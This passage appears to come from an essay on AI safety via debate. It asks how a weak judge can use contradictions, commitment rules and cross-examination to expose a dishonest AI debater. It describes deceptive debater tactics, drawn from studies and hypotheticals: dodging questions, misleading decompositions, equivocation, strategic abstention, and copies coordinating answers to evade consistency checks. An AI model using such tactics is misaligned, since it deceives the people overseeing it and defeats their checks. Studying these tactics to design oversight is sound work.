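The judge can also use the formula in reverse. To stay 90% sure of t after a valid refutation, the judge's doubts about the premises must add up to at least 90%. With five premises, the judge must have at least 18% doubt about one of them. If no premise deserves that much doubt, the judge should be less sure of t.

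### Why honest defenders get caught

Edgington mentions the paradox of the preface. An author believes every statement in her book, but she writes in the preface that the book is bound to contain a mistake. Her beliefs can't all be true, yet each seems reasonable.

Even an honest and very reliable defender is likely to say something false if it makes many claims. Suppose it makes 100 independent claims, each 99% likely to be true. The probability that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so at least one is false about 63% of the time. If it made only ten such claims, all would be true about 90% of the time.

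An attacker can turn a false claim into a contradiction only by finding other commitments of the defender's that conflict with it. A defender that answers in detail gives the attacker many commitments to search. So a judge who punishes every inconsistency gives defenders a reason to say as little as possible, even though vague answers are the least useful to a weak judge.

Such a judge also penalises a defender for admitting that it is fallible. Suppose the defender adds, like the author, that it has probably made a mistake somewhere. This contradicts its 100 claims, which together entail that it has made no mistake. The attacker can use those claims as premises in a valid refutation of the admission, but each premise has a 1% chance of being false. These chances add up to 100%, so the refutation puts no upper limit on the probability that the admission is true, which is 63%.

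The judge could ask whether the thesis depends on the mistake. In the code example, the defender's mistake about what the change writes to the log may have no bearing on whether the change is safe. Kraut makes a similar point about Socrates, who can have a good argument for one moral claim even if he holds inconsistent beliefs about others. But deciding which mistakes matter takes some understanding of the subject, and contradictions were appealing because the judge could recognise them without it.

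### Assuming that one debater is honest

The OpenAI team that studied non-expert judges in 2019 told them to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads. A judge who finds compelling evidence that a debater has lied or misled should therefore rule against that debater, which makes contradictions much more powerful. If both debaters agree on a claim, the judge can take it as true.

Suppose that a perfectly honest debater never makes a mistake. A defender that contradicts itself has said something false, so it can't be the honest debater. The attacker must be the honest one, so its answer is right. Under the same assumption, the judge has zero doubt about any premise that both debaters accept. If they accept every premise of a refutation, the doubts sum to zero, and t must be false. The judge can look for evidence of a lie instead of weighing two long arguments against each other,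 which the team thought could be much harder.

The team knew that the assumption might be false, since both debaters might lie, but argued that this need not matter. If judges who make the assumption prefer an honest debater to any dishonest one more than half the time, a debater's best strategy is to be honest, regardless of how the judge chooses between two liars.

The team doubted whether this would be enough for training, which improves a system by small steps. Early in training, both debaters may be dishonest. If the judge reliably prefers a completely honest debater but not the less dishonest of two liars, a debater that lies slightly less often wins no more debates, so training can't move it gradually towards honesty. One reader of the team's account suggested that the more blatant liar would usually be caught first, which would push training towards honesty. The reader added that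 this depends on how much judges reward a debater for being right about irrelevant points. It also seems to depend on how much each debater says, because a debater that makes more claims will make its first mistake sooner.

An honest debater can also be wrong about one claim in a hundred, and a judge who follows the instruction strictly will take any resulting contradiction as evidence of lying. Honest mistakes were probably rare in the team's debates, because the team mostly used short physics problems and preferred ones that the debaters understood deeply. They would be more common in a long answer about a large piece of software.

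### A falsehood can be consistent

A defender that never contradicts itself may still be wrong. Brickhouse and Smith give the example of someone who believes that Socrates is married to Xanthippe, which is true, and that he can fly, which is false but doesn't conflict with the first belief. Potter points out in *The Elenchus and Ineradicable Truth* that exposing inconsistency is a way to find the truth only if consistency is a good guide to truth.

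Removing a contradiction can even make things worse. Davidson observes that some of our beliefs are almost certainly false, though we don't know which, so making our beliefs consistent may as easily reduce our knowledge as increase it. A defender faced with a valid refutation of a false thesis can restore consistency by giving up one of the true premises, which leaves it with the false thesis and one fewer true belief.

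A dishonest mechanic could lie without contradicting himself. He tells the customer that her battery measured 11.5 volts, that a battery with that reading is failing, and that a failing battery needs replacing. These answers are consistent and support his thesis. If the battery actually measured 12.6 volts, her friend can't show that by questioning him about his answers, so somebody has to measure the battery.

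How much a defender proves by surviving the questions depends on how often a defender of a false thesis would have failed. Suppose half the defenders are honest, and each makes 100 claims of the kind described above. If the attacker can turn every mistake into a contradiction, honest defenders survive 37% of the time. Suppose dishonest defenders prepare their stories carefully and survive 90% of the time. Then only about 29% of the survivors are honest, and the judge should trust a defender less for having survived. These figures are invented, and a real attacker would miss many honest mistakes. But a judge can't count survival in a defender's favour without some idea of both survival rates.

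Surviving many different attackers should count for more than surviving one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works*, Vlastos thought Socrates had grounds for keeping beliefs that had been well tested and not refuted. Brickhouse and Smith stress that Socrates had tested his beliefs repeatedly, on many people. Repetition helps only if each new attacker has a fresh chance of exposing the falsehood. A false but consistent story could survive any number of questions about its consistency.

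### Treating a contradiction as open to dispute

In AI debate as described so far, an exposed contradiction costs the defender the debate. Bradley Allen's system, the subject of *Elenchus*, treats it as a proposal instead. When the language model proposes a tension between things the human expert has affirmed or denied, the expert has three possible replies:

- *Retract* one of the commitments or denials.
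- *Refine* one of them, so that the conflict disappears.
- *Contest* the tension, denying that there is a conflict.

If the expert retracts or refines a claim, that counts as accepting the inference behind the tension. If the expert contests the tension, the system drops it, so a contradiction the model identified by mistake wastes only one turn. The model is also instructed to interpret each claim in its strongest plausible form before challenging it, which an attacker in a debate has little reason to do.

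Allen tried the system on a 350-word passage from PROV-O, a web standard for recording where data came from. The expert had co-edited the family of specifications that includes PROV-O. The model extracted ten commitments from the passage and raised seven challenges, mostly about points the passage left unclear. Six of the seven matched design problems that other researchers had reconstructed from the working group's records, which included 8,820 emails and 152 teleconferences. The session ended with 19 commitments and nine accepted inferences.

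One of the expert's commitments was that a single relation in the standard was enough to establish that descriptions in different contexts concern the same thing. Further questions showed that other relations had logical properties this one lacked, and the expert remembered that another document had extended the standard on this point. The expert then retracted the commitment and replaced it with a more accurate one. In a debate, an honest defender might have lost because of the same exchange.

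Allen describes the case study as an illustration, not an evaluation. It involved one expert who already knew the standard's problems, so it doesn't show that the model can find contradictions its user has missed. The system also has no remedy for tensions the model misses, so an unchallenged position may still contain them.

The arrangement depends on the expert having the final say. The expert gains nothing by contesting a real conflict, but a defender in AI debate does, so the judge would have to rule on contested contradictions, which requires understanding the inference. A dishonest defender could also abuse retraction by withdrawing whichever premise it needs least, and a language model might give up a true claim simply because somebody challenged it. A debate that allowed these replies would need rules about when a defender may retract a statement.

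## How can the defender be made to answer?

A refutation by contradiction depends on the defender's answers, so a defender can avoid it by giving none. In an ordinary argument, nobody has to reply to a question. In 2019, an OpenAI team studying non-expert judges found that dishonest debaters took full advantage of this freedom.

### Debates with no duty to answer

In the team's debates, human experts stood in for highly capable AI systems. One debater defended the correct answer and was honest throughout, while the other defended a clearly worse one. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky problems. One problem is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on the debate.

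In the early free-text debates, debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, with no rules about what a statement had to contain. The team first planned to show the transcripts to large numbers of online crowd workers, but worried that they would rush. It instead used smart, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably.

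Dishonest debaters avoided questions by ignoring them or pretending not to understand them. They also complained that a question was too vague and asked one of their own, which helped them steer the debate. Judges struggled to track which questions had been answered. Often the debaters just repeated the most persuasive parts of their cases in slightly different words and never reached a narrow point that the judge could settle.

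A dishonest debater could also do well without dodging questions, by breaking the problem down in a misleading way and then making claims that were each true but led to the wrong answer. An honest debater who spent the debate attacking that breakdown seemed to do worse than one who presented their own argument.

The team ran these trials to find problems, so the results show that evasion can work on attentive judges but not how often it does. In response, the team made the format more rigid. Both debaters state their claims at the same time and then object to each other's. The next round covers only one disputed claim, and the judge decides the debate on the final round. This makes it harder to change the subject, though a debater may still change what its words mean.

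### Declaring an answer in advance

A weaker obligation is to state the thesis before the argument starts. In the handwritten-digit experiment in *AI safety via debate*, a judge who saw six random pixels and no debate identified 59.4% of the digits. Debate raised this to 88.9% when the lying debater had to declare its false answer beforehand, and the declaration accounted for about half of the improvement. With four pixels, the judge started at 48.2%, and the declaration accounted for more than two thirds of the improvement.

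These comparisons are slightly uneven because the judge considered all ten digits when there was no declaration, but only the two digits the players had named when there was one. Choosing between two digits is easier than choosing among ten, even without a debate, so some of the rise from 59.4% to 88.9% comes from the easier question. However, the researchers also gave the liar that had to declare an advantage, by playing a separate game for each of the nine false digits and counting the image as a win for the liar if it won any of them.

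When the defender declares a thesis, the attacker has something to refute but no premises to refute it with. In the code example, the defender declared from the start that the change was safe, but it could still have responded to every question by complaining about the wording. The attacker also needs a rule that makes the defender answer questions.

### Conceding, denying and doubting

Medieval logicians worked out such rules for a kind of disputation called *obligationes*, named after the duties the defender took on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes* describes the most studied version, in which an "opponent" puts forward a statement, often a false one, and a "respondent" agrees to uphold it. The opponent then proposes other statements one at a time, and the respondent must reply to each with "I concede it", "I deny it" or "I doubt it".

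Walter Burley's rules, which were perhaps the standard ones, tell the respondent which reply to give:

- Concede the statement if it follows from the one you are upholding, together with everything you have conceded and the opposite of everything you have denied.
- Deny it if its opposite follows from them.
- Otherwise, answer from what you know. Concede it if you know that it is true, deny it if you know that it is false, and doubt it if you don't know.

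In a short example round, the opponent asks the respondent to uphold the false statement that Atlanta is the capital of Pennsylvania, and the respondent agrees. The opponent then proposes that Atlanta lies south of the Mason-Dixon Line, the old boundary between Pennsylvania and the states to its south. The respondent concedes this because it is true and the first statement neither implies nor contradicts it. Next, the opponent proposes that the capital of Pennsylvania lies south of the line. This is false, but it follows from the two statements the respondent has already accepted, so he must concede it.

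If the opponent proposes the same two statements in the opposite order, the respondent has to deny both. He first denies that the capital of Pennsylvania is south of the line, because it isn't and nothing yet obliges him to say that it is. But he is also upholding that Atlanta is the capital, so he must then deny that Atlanta is south of the line, although he knows that it is.

Order would matter in the same way in the code example. Suppose the defender defends the thesis that the change is safe, follows Burley's rules, and believes all four of the attacker's premises. Whichever premise comes last will conflict with the thesis and the other three, so the defender will have to deny it. The attacker should therefore ask for the generalisation p2 earlier and end with a premise that the judge can check in the code, such as p1.

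*Medieval obligationes as logical games of consistency maintenance* (Dutilh Novaes, 2005) treats the disputation as a game with a time limit. The respondent loses if he concedes a contradictory set of statements before time runs out, and otherwise he wins. Under Burley's rules, a respondent who starts from a consistent statement and makes no mistakes will always win, even if the statement is false. But he may have to accept other falsehoods to maintain it, and a judge in AI debate might be able to check one of them.

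The opponent can even choose which falsehood the respondent concedes. Suppose the respondent upholds p, knowing that it is false, and the opponent wants him to concede q, which can be any statement consistent with p. The opponent first proposes "either p is false or q is true". The respondent knows that p is false, so he has to concede this. Together with p, it entails q, so he has to concede q as well. This works against a defender that upholds a thesis it knows to be false but answers everything else truthfully. A defender that also lied about the first proposal would deny it, as an honest believer in p would if q were absurd.

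Roger Swyneshed, writing in the 1330s, had the respondent compare each proposal only with the original statement and ignore his other answers. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone sitting in Oxford upholds that he is in Rome or running. He then concedes that he is not in Rome and that he is not running. Swyneshed accepted that a respondent might concede three statements that cannot all be true. His rule is easier for the respondent, who doesn't have to remember his answers, but it would be useless to an attacker in AI debate, who needs to combine the defender's answers.

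### Commitment stores

Modern dialogue games keep the answers in a *commitment store*, a public list of what each player has stated or accepted. The philosopher Charles Hamblin used such lists in games he published in 1970, and Mackenzie's game DC followed in 1979. In *Computational Uses of Philosophical Dialogue Theories* (1996), Moore and Hobbes adapted DC for software that would debate with students. The store appealed to them partly because it records commitments rather than beliefs, so a computer can argue without anyone having to say it has beliefs.

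Their version has five moves:

| Move | Effect on the stores | Permitted replies |
|---|---|---|
| State P | Adds P to both players' stores | Any legal move |
| Ask whether P | None | "P", "not P" or "no commitment to P" |
| Ask why P | Adds P to the hearer's store and removes it from the speaker's | Withdraw P, give a reason, or show that the speaker's own commitments imply P |
| Withdraw P | Removes P from the speaker's store | Any legal move |
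| Demand a resolution | None | Withdraw one of the conflicting commitments, or accept the disputed consequence |

A statement by either player goes into both players' commitment stores, so a defender that doesn't object to a claim is committed to it until withdrawing it. Neither player may state something both are already committed to. This rule would have prevented some of the repetition in the OpenAI team's debates.

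The resolution demand makes a refutation possible. Suppose the code defender has accepted that the change adds a function without a required check, and that any such change is unsafe. The attacker asks whether this change is unsafe, and the defender answers "no commitment". Since the conclusion follows directly from the defender's store, the attacker may demand a resolution. The defender must then accept that the change is unsafe or withdraw one of the two premises.

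An attacker can demand this only for immediate consequences, which follow by an argument pattern both players recognise as valid. Mackenzie wanted to identify these patterns by observing which inferences people find it bizarre to deny. In a longer argument, the attacker has to get each intermediate conclusion accepted first. This gives the defender more chances to object, but it also gives a weak judge smaller steps to follow.

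A language model can play a game like this. De Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, put rules derived from DC into the instructions of GPT-4 Turbo, which then debated people. In early tests the rules did too little to make the model concede, and it sometimes questioned every point a person made. The researchers limited the number of questions and told the model to concede when it could no longer support its own view or refute the other person's. AI debate would need a similar limit on questions, because an attacker that can compel answers could use up a defender's turns on trivial ones.

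### When may the defender take an answer back?

A defender can resolve a contradiction by withdrawing a premise, and if it can do this freely, the attacker may never win. Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, gives the example of someone who grants that a man is trustworthy, is told that they must therefore accept his statement, and then says that perhaps he is not trustworthy after all. In one of Hamblin's games, both players can keep retracting forever.

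A ban on retraction would also be a mistake. Krabbe points out that a dispute ends only when somebody gives up a claim or a doubt, and that someone who never retracts anything, even when faced with a good argument, is unreasonable. The problem is to allow useful retractions while preventing disruptive ones.

His solution, developed with Douglas Walton, is to use different rules for different kinds of commitment. A speaker has to defend an *assertion* if someone challenges it. A *concession* only lets the other player use the statement in an argument. In AI debate, the thesis and the defender's own reasons would be assertions, while the premises it grants to the attacker would be concessions. If the defender grants p2, the attacker can't then ask it to prove p2. A judge should therefore not assume that the defender has any evidence for what it granted.

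A player who retracts the thesis loses the dispute about it, and one who retracts a reason loses the argument that used it. In Krabbe's example, Peter says that good skating weather will last because, according to John, the almanac says so. When Olga questions the almanac, Peter gives it up and points to weather reports instead. John's word was only useful as evidence of what the almanac says, so Peter loses that reason too, and Olga would be wasting her time asking whether John is reliable. Peter can still defend the thesis with the weather reports.

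The rules for concessions could depend on the stage of the debate. Walton and Krabbe combine a permissive main discussion with stricter discussions inside it. An AI debate might let the defender correct its answers while the attacker is still asking questions, then hold the defender to them once the attacker states the derivation. But this would benefit an attacker that had hidden its plan, because a defender that had granted p2 too broadly might not notice until it saw the derivation, when it could no longer correct its answer.

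Another option is to let the defender retract a premise late, but require it to deny the premise and give a reason. The judge learns little if the defender merely withdraws p2. But if the defender says p2 is false because some functions receive input that earlier code has already checked, the two sides can debate whether earlier code checks this input. An honest defender should often be able to give such a reason, while a dishonest one would have to invent one, which the attacker could then question.

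The defender should also not be able to withdraw a premise and quietly restore it later. In *Elenchus*, retracting a premise counts as accepting the conflict. Under that rule, a code defender that withdrew p2 would have accepted that the four premises rule out its thesis, so it could restore p2 only by giving up another premise or the thesis.

### Answering without committing

A defender who is required to answer can still say nothing useful, for example by rejecting the question. In its 2020 account, the OpenAI team considered a debater who, when asked whether some claim C is true, replies that C is badly framed and can't really be called true or false. The team argued that this debater should not be able to use C later to advance an argument, because the opponent could show the judge the earlier reply. A debater needs specific claims to make a case, so it can't be vague about everything.

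This works if the defender needs C, but the attacker is the one who needs the premises of a refutation. Suppose the code defender refuses to say whether the file name comes from the customer. It can no longer argue that the change is safe because the name comes from the shop's own records, but it can still argue that the change passed all its tests. Refusing p1 would then not hurt its case. The team suggested rephrasing the question to meet the debater's complaint and, if the debater still wouldn't answer, quoting the refusal to the judge as evidence of evasion. The team accepted that some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat its rules.

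The defender can also abstain. DC allows the answer "no commitment", and Burley's respondent may say "I doubt it". Neither answer has to be final. Under Burley's rules, a respondent may doubt a statement and later have to concede it because he has since denied something else. De Wynter and Yuan gave their model a stricter rule. Once it had answered "no commitment" on the subject of the debate, it had to keep giving that answer, even if it had an argument for one side. This rule stops a defender from saving an answer for a better moment, but it also stops an honest defender from answering once it has worked the problem out.

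If a judge looks only for contradictions, a defender that abstains will look very consistent. Mohammad and Hasan, in *Coherence Under Commitment*, propose a way to measure this. They ask a model about a statement φ and, separately, about its negation ¬φ, and record the probability it gives to "yes" each time. The commitment score is the sum:

c(φ) = p(φ) + p(¬φ)

A model that gives 0.9 to a statement φ and 0.1 to its negation has a score of 1. A model that gives 0.05 to each has a score of only 0.1. It passes a consistency test because it never affirms both sides, but its answers give no information about φ. A score well above 1 means that the model leans towards yes on both sides, which is a contradiction.

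Mohammad and Hasan tested four small open models on 204 logic problems. Qwen2.5-3B hardly ever contradicted itself, but it committed to an answer on only 7.4% of the problems, or about 15. TinyLlama-1.1B committed to an answer on 79.4% and violated consistency on every problem. A test that measured only consistency would rank Qwen first. The models have one to three billion parameters, far fewer than any system that people would want to oversee by debate, so the results are better evidence about the test than about likely debaters.

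The judge could penalize abstaining. Suppose that a false answer always loses the debate, for a penalty of 1 point, and that the penalty for "no commitment" is 0.1. A defender that is 95% sure of its answer expects to lose 0.05 by giving it, so it should answer. One that is only 80% sure expects to lose 0.2, so it should abstain. The penalty therefore encourages a defender to answer whenever it is more than 90% sure. But a dishonest defender that knows the answer and finds it damaging can also abstain and lose only 0.1, and the judge can't tell from the penalty whether a defender was unsure or dishonest.

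*AI safety via debate* recommends that the judge reward a debater for admitting ignorance only if it successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. This makes "I don't know" a claim that the other debater can refute. In the holiday example, Alice might say that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare, and Bob could reply with an advantage of Bali that nothing about Alaska offsets. Another example in the paper is a debate of at most 100 moves about who wins a long board game. If Alice says that the game is too long to settle, they play it, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, her excuse was false. The rule catches only some mistakes. People will notice if debaters plead ignorance so often that debate is useless, but they may not notice when a debater should have pleaded ignorance and its opponent couldn't show it.

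A defender could also say yes to everything. In most debates this would be foolish, because the attacker could ask for the premises it needs. It makes more sense under a rule proposed by one reader of the OpenAI team's account. Under that rule, a defender loses if it and a separate copy of it answer the same yes-or-no question differently, which never happens if both always say yes. Another reader suggested reversing questions at random, so that one copy might be asked whether an animal is a dog and the other whether it is *not* a dog. If both then said yes, they would contradict each other.

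For this to work, a separate coin toss must decide whether each copy gets the original question or its reversal. If the copies always received opposite versions, they could agree in advance that one would say yes and the other no, and their answers would always be consistent. With separate tosses, any fixed pattern of answers fails half the time, and the chance of surviving five questions is about 3%. The copies must also be unable to tell which version is the original, or they could say yes to originals and no to reversals. An attacker that uses only questions that reverse easily may have to give up some of its best ones.

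### Questions that deserve no direct answer

These rules can hurt an honest defender when the question assumes something false. Suppose the attacker asks whether the shop has fixed the flaw that let customers read one another's invoices, but there never was such a flaw. A defender who answers "yes" concedes that there was one, and answering "no" suggests that it is still there. Answering "no commitment" sounds as if the defender has something to hide.

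The rules could require the attacker to establish the presupposition first. It would have to ask whether the flaw ever existed, and could ask about the repair only if the defender said yes. A public commitment store makes this fairly easy to enforce, since anyone can check whether the defender has accepted what the question assumes. However, the attacker has to ask an extra question, and someone still has to notice the assumption.

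The rules could also let the defender reject a question by naming the assumption it thinks is false. A reply such as "There has never been a flaw of that kind" would go into the store like any other statement, and the attacker could challenge it. A dishonest defender could use this reply too, but it would have to deny something specific, unlike the debaters in 2019 who pretended not to understand a question.

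Some questions have no false assumption but are too vague for a yes or a no. One reader of the OpenAI team's account gave the example "Are viruses alive?", where it is more informative to describe how viruses resemble living things and how they differ. The team found a related problem while constructing dishonest arguments about some physics questions that had seemed promising. The questions left something out, and there was a reasonable case for a different answer. So a debater who complains about a question may be right, even if the complaint also helps their side.

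William of Ockham, another medieval logician, let the respondent "distinguish" as well as concede, deny or doubt. A code defender could do this if the attacker asked whether the change was "safe". It might answer that the change is safe in the sense that it won't crash the shop's website, but not in the sense that customers can't reach private files. This answer is better than a plain yes, but the judge then has to make sure neither debater later switches between the two meanings.

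## How can the defender be held to one meaning?

If a defender uses "safe" in two senses, it can say that the code change is safe and later say that it isn't, and both statements can be true even though they seem to contradict each other. A defender can also contradict itself in different words without the judge noticing. An attacker that wants to win by contradiction has to deal with both problems.

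### The same thing in the same respect

In *On Sophistical Refutations*, Aristotle defines refutation to exclude merely verbal contradictions. The attacker must deny the same attribute the defender affirmed, in the same respect, relation, manner and time. The denial must follow necessarily from what the defender granted, and it can't be one of the premises.

His example is the word "double". Two is double one but not double three, so someone can truthfully say both that two is double and that it isn't. One thing can also be double another in length but not in breadth, or double it now but not later.

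False refutations are easy to miss because people argue with words in place of the things they stand for. Aristotle compares this to calculating with counters, where people assume that whatever holds for the counters also holds for what they are counting. But there are finitely many words and infinitely many things, so one word has to cover several. According to *The Aristotelian elenchus*, Aristotle treats equivocation, the use of one word in two senses, as the most common kind of false refutation.

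Aristotle says that non-experts regularly refute experts with arguments that rely on some incidental feature of a thing. For example, a triangle is a figure whose angles add up to two right angles, but being a figure isn't the reason they do. An expert who isn't used to drawing such distinctions says yes to the wrong question, or the audience thinks he has, and an honest AI defender could lose in the same way.

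Aristotle advises the answerer to prepare for this. If the questioner begins by asking whether the same thing can be both double and not double, Aristotle says the answerer should reply that it can, though not in the way that would count as a refutation. The code defender could say the same about "safe" and "not safe" before the attacker combines the defender's answers.

### What a paraphrase costs the attacker

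Aristotle's definition also requires the same name, so a synonym isn't enough. If the dispute is about a doublet and the attacker reaches a conclusion about a cloak, the conclusion may be true, but the attacker hasn't proved it. Aristotle says the attacker must ask another question to establish that the two words mean the same thing. The answer is a bridging premise.

In the code example, the defender agreed that the function passes every file name on unchanged, and the attacker treated this as an admission that the function doesn't validate its input. But the attacker never asked the defender to agree that a function that passes every file name on unchanged doesn't validate its input.

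The attacker needed this bridging premise only because it hid its plan, and the defender could refuse the premise with some justification. A function might compare each name with a list of permitted names, alert the staff if the name isn't listed, and pass it on anyway. If validating input means checking that it is of a permitted kind before using it, this function validates its input even though it doesn't block any names.

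Bridging premises weaken a refutation in the same way as any other extra premises. If each of the four premises in the code refutation needs one, a defender that accepts 95% of premises will accept all eight 66% of the time, compared with 81% for the original four. A judge with a 5% doubt about each premise can then conclude only that the thesis is at most 40% likely, rather than at most 20%.

Yes-or-no questions help, because a defender who says yes accepts the attacker's wording. The attacker can then use the thesis's wording in its questions, so it needs fewer bridges. A defender who can answer in its own words has no reason to use the attacker's. Even an honest defender might prefer "passes every name on unchanged" to "doesn't validate", because it is more precise.

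The attacker could also ask for definitions at the start, when the defender can't yet tell what they are for. But each definition uses up a turn and contains more words that may need defining.

### Games in which repeating a statement is enough

The dialogue games of the German logician Paul Lorenzen are a kind of debating game that avoids the wording problem. A "proponent" defends a logical formula and an "opponent" attacks it. *Toward a structure theory for Lorenzen dialogue games* (2013) sets out one rule of these games: the proponent may assert an atomic formula only after the opponent has asserted it. An atomic formula is one with no logical parts, such as the single letter p.

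*Logical Semantics, Dialogical Argumentation, and Textual Entailment* (2020) explains how players attack more complex formulas. A player attacks "if F, then G" by asserting F and asking the opponent to assert G. A player attacks "F and G" by choosing one part and asking the opponent to assert it.

Suppose the proponent defends "if p and q, then p":

1. The opponent asserts "p and q", and asks for p.
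2. The proponent can't assert p yet, because the opponent has asserted it only as part of a larger formula. So the proponent attacks "p and q" and asks for its first part.
3. The opponent asserts p.
4. The proponent now asserts p as well.

The opponent has no legal move left. Under the rules in *Dialogues for proof search* (2014), this means that the proponent has won.

Lorenzen's proponent defends a formula, but its position is like that of an attacker in AI debate who has obtained all its premises. The attacker defends the claim "if p1, p2, p3 and p4, then not-t", and can do so by repeating what the defender has granted. In Lorenzen's games, nobody can object that p meant something else the first time. In English, a defender can make that objection even when the attacker repeats the defender's exact words. If the attacker changes the words, it needs a bridging premise.

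### Why the judge can't just assume good faith

In ordinary conversation, people usually work out which meaning a speaker intends. The philosopher Paul Grice explained that they do this by assuming, roughly, that the speaker is trying to contribute to the conversation, which he called the "cooperative principle". Glazer and Rubinstein argue in *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate* that this principle makes no sense in a debate, because the listener doesn't know whether a debater shares their interests or is trying to manipulate them. If a judge gave every ambiguous statement its most sensible meaning in context, a dishonest defender could switch meanings partway through the debate.

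Listeners in a debate still read more into a statement than its literal content. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students at Tel Aviv University to imagine arguing with Michael about whether a new band is good, in front of their friend Alice. Michael praises the musician on the far left. The students could reply that the musician next to him was terrible, or that the one fourth from the left was. About 66% thought the first reply more persuasive. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that mentioning a more distant musician sounds like an admission that the ones in between were good. In a similar experiment, people thought an argument about Manila answered one about Bangkok better than an argument about Brussels did, although the distance between the cities was irrelevant.

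They then show that this habit can be reasonable. In their model, the listener wants to choose the side that most of five facts support, and each fact is equally likely to favour either side. Both debaters know all five facts, but each may present only one, which must be true and support that debater's side. Debater 1 speaks first.

There are 32 possible combinations of facts. Suppose the listener ignores which facts the debaters choose. If every reply defeats debater 1, debater 2 wins whenever at least one fact supports its side, and the listener is wrong in 15 of the 32 cases. If no reply defeats debater 1, the listener is wrong in 15 other cases.

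The best possible rule is wrong in only three cases. It accepts only certain replies to each fact. For example, if debater 1 presents fact 1, debater 2 can win only by presenting fact 2. If debater 2 presents fact 3 instead, the listener can conclude that fact 2 supports debater 1.

A judge in AI debate could treat wording in a similar way. If the attacker asks whether the function validates its input and the defender replies that it "handles names in the usual way", the judge could take this as a sign that the defender can't truthfully say yes. But the debaters in the model can't lie, whereas a dishonest code defender could say yes. The judge might also penalise an honest defender who avoided the attacker's word because it was inaccurate.

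### One claim with two meanings

The OpenAI team that studied non-expert judges in 2019 found that dishonest debaters could use ambiguity to defend a bad argument. Barnes and colleagues describe the general pattern. A defender supports Y by claiming that X is true and that X implies Y. But X has two reasonable meanings, X1 and X2, and neither supports the whole argument:

| Meaning of X | Is it true? | Does it imply Y? |
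|---|---|---|
| X1 | Yes | No |
| X2 | No | Yes |

The defender claims to have meant X1 when the attacker says that X is false, but X2 when the attacker says that X doesn't imply Y. This is much like the *motte-and-bailey* fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim but retreats to a weaker one when challenged.

For example, suppose the shop's software checks that a file name isn't too long, but not that the file belongs to the customer. The defender says that the software checks the name, and that the change is safe if the software checks the name. The first statement is true if "checks the name" means checking its length, and the second is plausible if it means checking that the file belongs to the customer.

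If there were only two meanings, the attacker could ask which one the defender intended. Holding the defender to one meaning is harder when nobody can explain the concept precisely in the space available. The team limited each argument to 250 characters. The judge can't rule against everyone who says something ambiguous, because an honest debater with so little space will also say ambiguous things.

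One of the team's physics problems involved an iceberg with a large air bubble in it, floating in a tub of water. A debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases, and the water spills over. The displacement is the amount of water that the iceberg pushes aside. The argument depends on what "the iceberg" includes:

| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Does its displacement increase? | Would the increase make the water spill over? |
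|---|---|---|
| The ice and the air | No | Yes |
| Only the ice | Yes | No |

When the air escapes, more of the ice is below the waterline, but the total displacement stays the same because the air bubble was already pushing water aside. The debater could say that "the iceberg" meant only the ice if the attacker denied that the displacement increases, or the ice and the air if the attacker denied that the water would spill over.

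The phrase "displacement due to the iceberg" has other ambiguities. It can mean the volume of ice below the waterline, or the larger displacement that the weight of the ice causes. "Weight" can mean the downward force the iceberg exerts or its mass multiplied by gravity, which differ slightly because air buoys the iceberg up. The iceberg also displaces air as well as water. Combining these choices gives at least a dozen meanings.

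The attacker could point out that the defender used the total displacement to argue that the water spills over, but then defended only a claim about the ice. Barnes and colleagues say this might sometimes work but doesn't seem reliable. They expect the problem to be much worse with concepts less familiar than displacement, which a judge can understand fairly easily.

Even counting small numbers can be ambiguous in this way. In one example, the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, not four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It splits the range in two and counts three primes up to 5 and two primes between 5 and 10. The word "between" leaves open whether the second range includes 5.

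If the second range includes 5, the debater is right that it contains two primes, 5 and 7, but has counted 5 twice, so the two counts don't add up to the number of primes up to 10. If the second range doesn't include 5, the counts can be added, but the second one is wrong because the range contains only 7. An honest attacker has to find out which error the debater has made before choosing what to challenge.

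### Questioning an earlier copy

The team's solution was *cross-examination*, which lets a debater question earlier copies of its opponent. It works as follows:

1. The attacker chooses something the defender wrote earlier and asks a question about it, in at most 200 characters.
2. The question goes to a copy of the defender as it was just after writing that text.
3. The copy answers, also in at most 200 characters. It knows nothing about the later debate, so it can't adjust its answer to suit what has happened since.
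4. The attacker may put the question to several copies, perhaps ten, which can't communicate with one another.
5. The attacker decides which part of the defender's argument to challenge, and may show the judge one of the questions and answers.

With a language model, this can be as simple as giving the model the transcript up to the chosen point and asking the question. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only what the attacker decides to show.

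In the prime-counting example, the attacker asks the debater to define "between 5 and 10" using the symbols "<", ">" and "=". The debater answers that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The attacker now knows the second count is wrong and challenges it. If the debater had said the range included 5, the attacker would have challenged the addition instead.

In the iceberg example, the attacker asks whether the displacement is of the ice and the air or only of the ice. If the copies usually say only the ice, the attacker accepts that this displacement increases but denies that the water must spill over. If they usually say both, the attacker challenges the statement that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking. Either way, the attacker can quote the copy if the defender tries to change the meaning later.

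A defender can still give inconsistent answers, but the attacker can then show them to the judge. The attacker asks each copy the same question, so it needs no bridging premise to show that a yes from one contradicts a no from another. The copies also have the same context, so the defender can't easily claim that the answers referred to different times or respects.

Cross-examination therefore commits the defender to many details without making it write them all down. The attacker can ask about any of them, and the judge needs to see only one or two answers. Cross-examination can also get the defender to take a position before the main argument begins, which may give the debaters agreed claims to use later.

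One reader of the team's account asked whether an honest debater could have the same trouble as a dishonest one. For example, it might use x to mean 4 in one step of an argument and 2 in another, because it squared the number in one of them. The reader thought context would probably make the meaning clear. Each question is about a particular piece of text and goes to a copy of the defender from the moment it wrote that text, so an honest defender can explain what x meant in that step.

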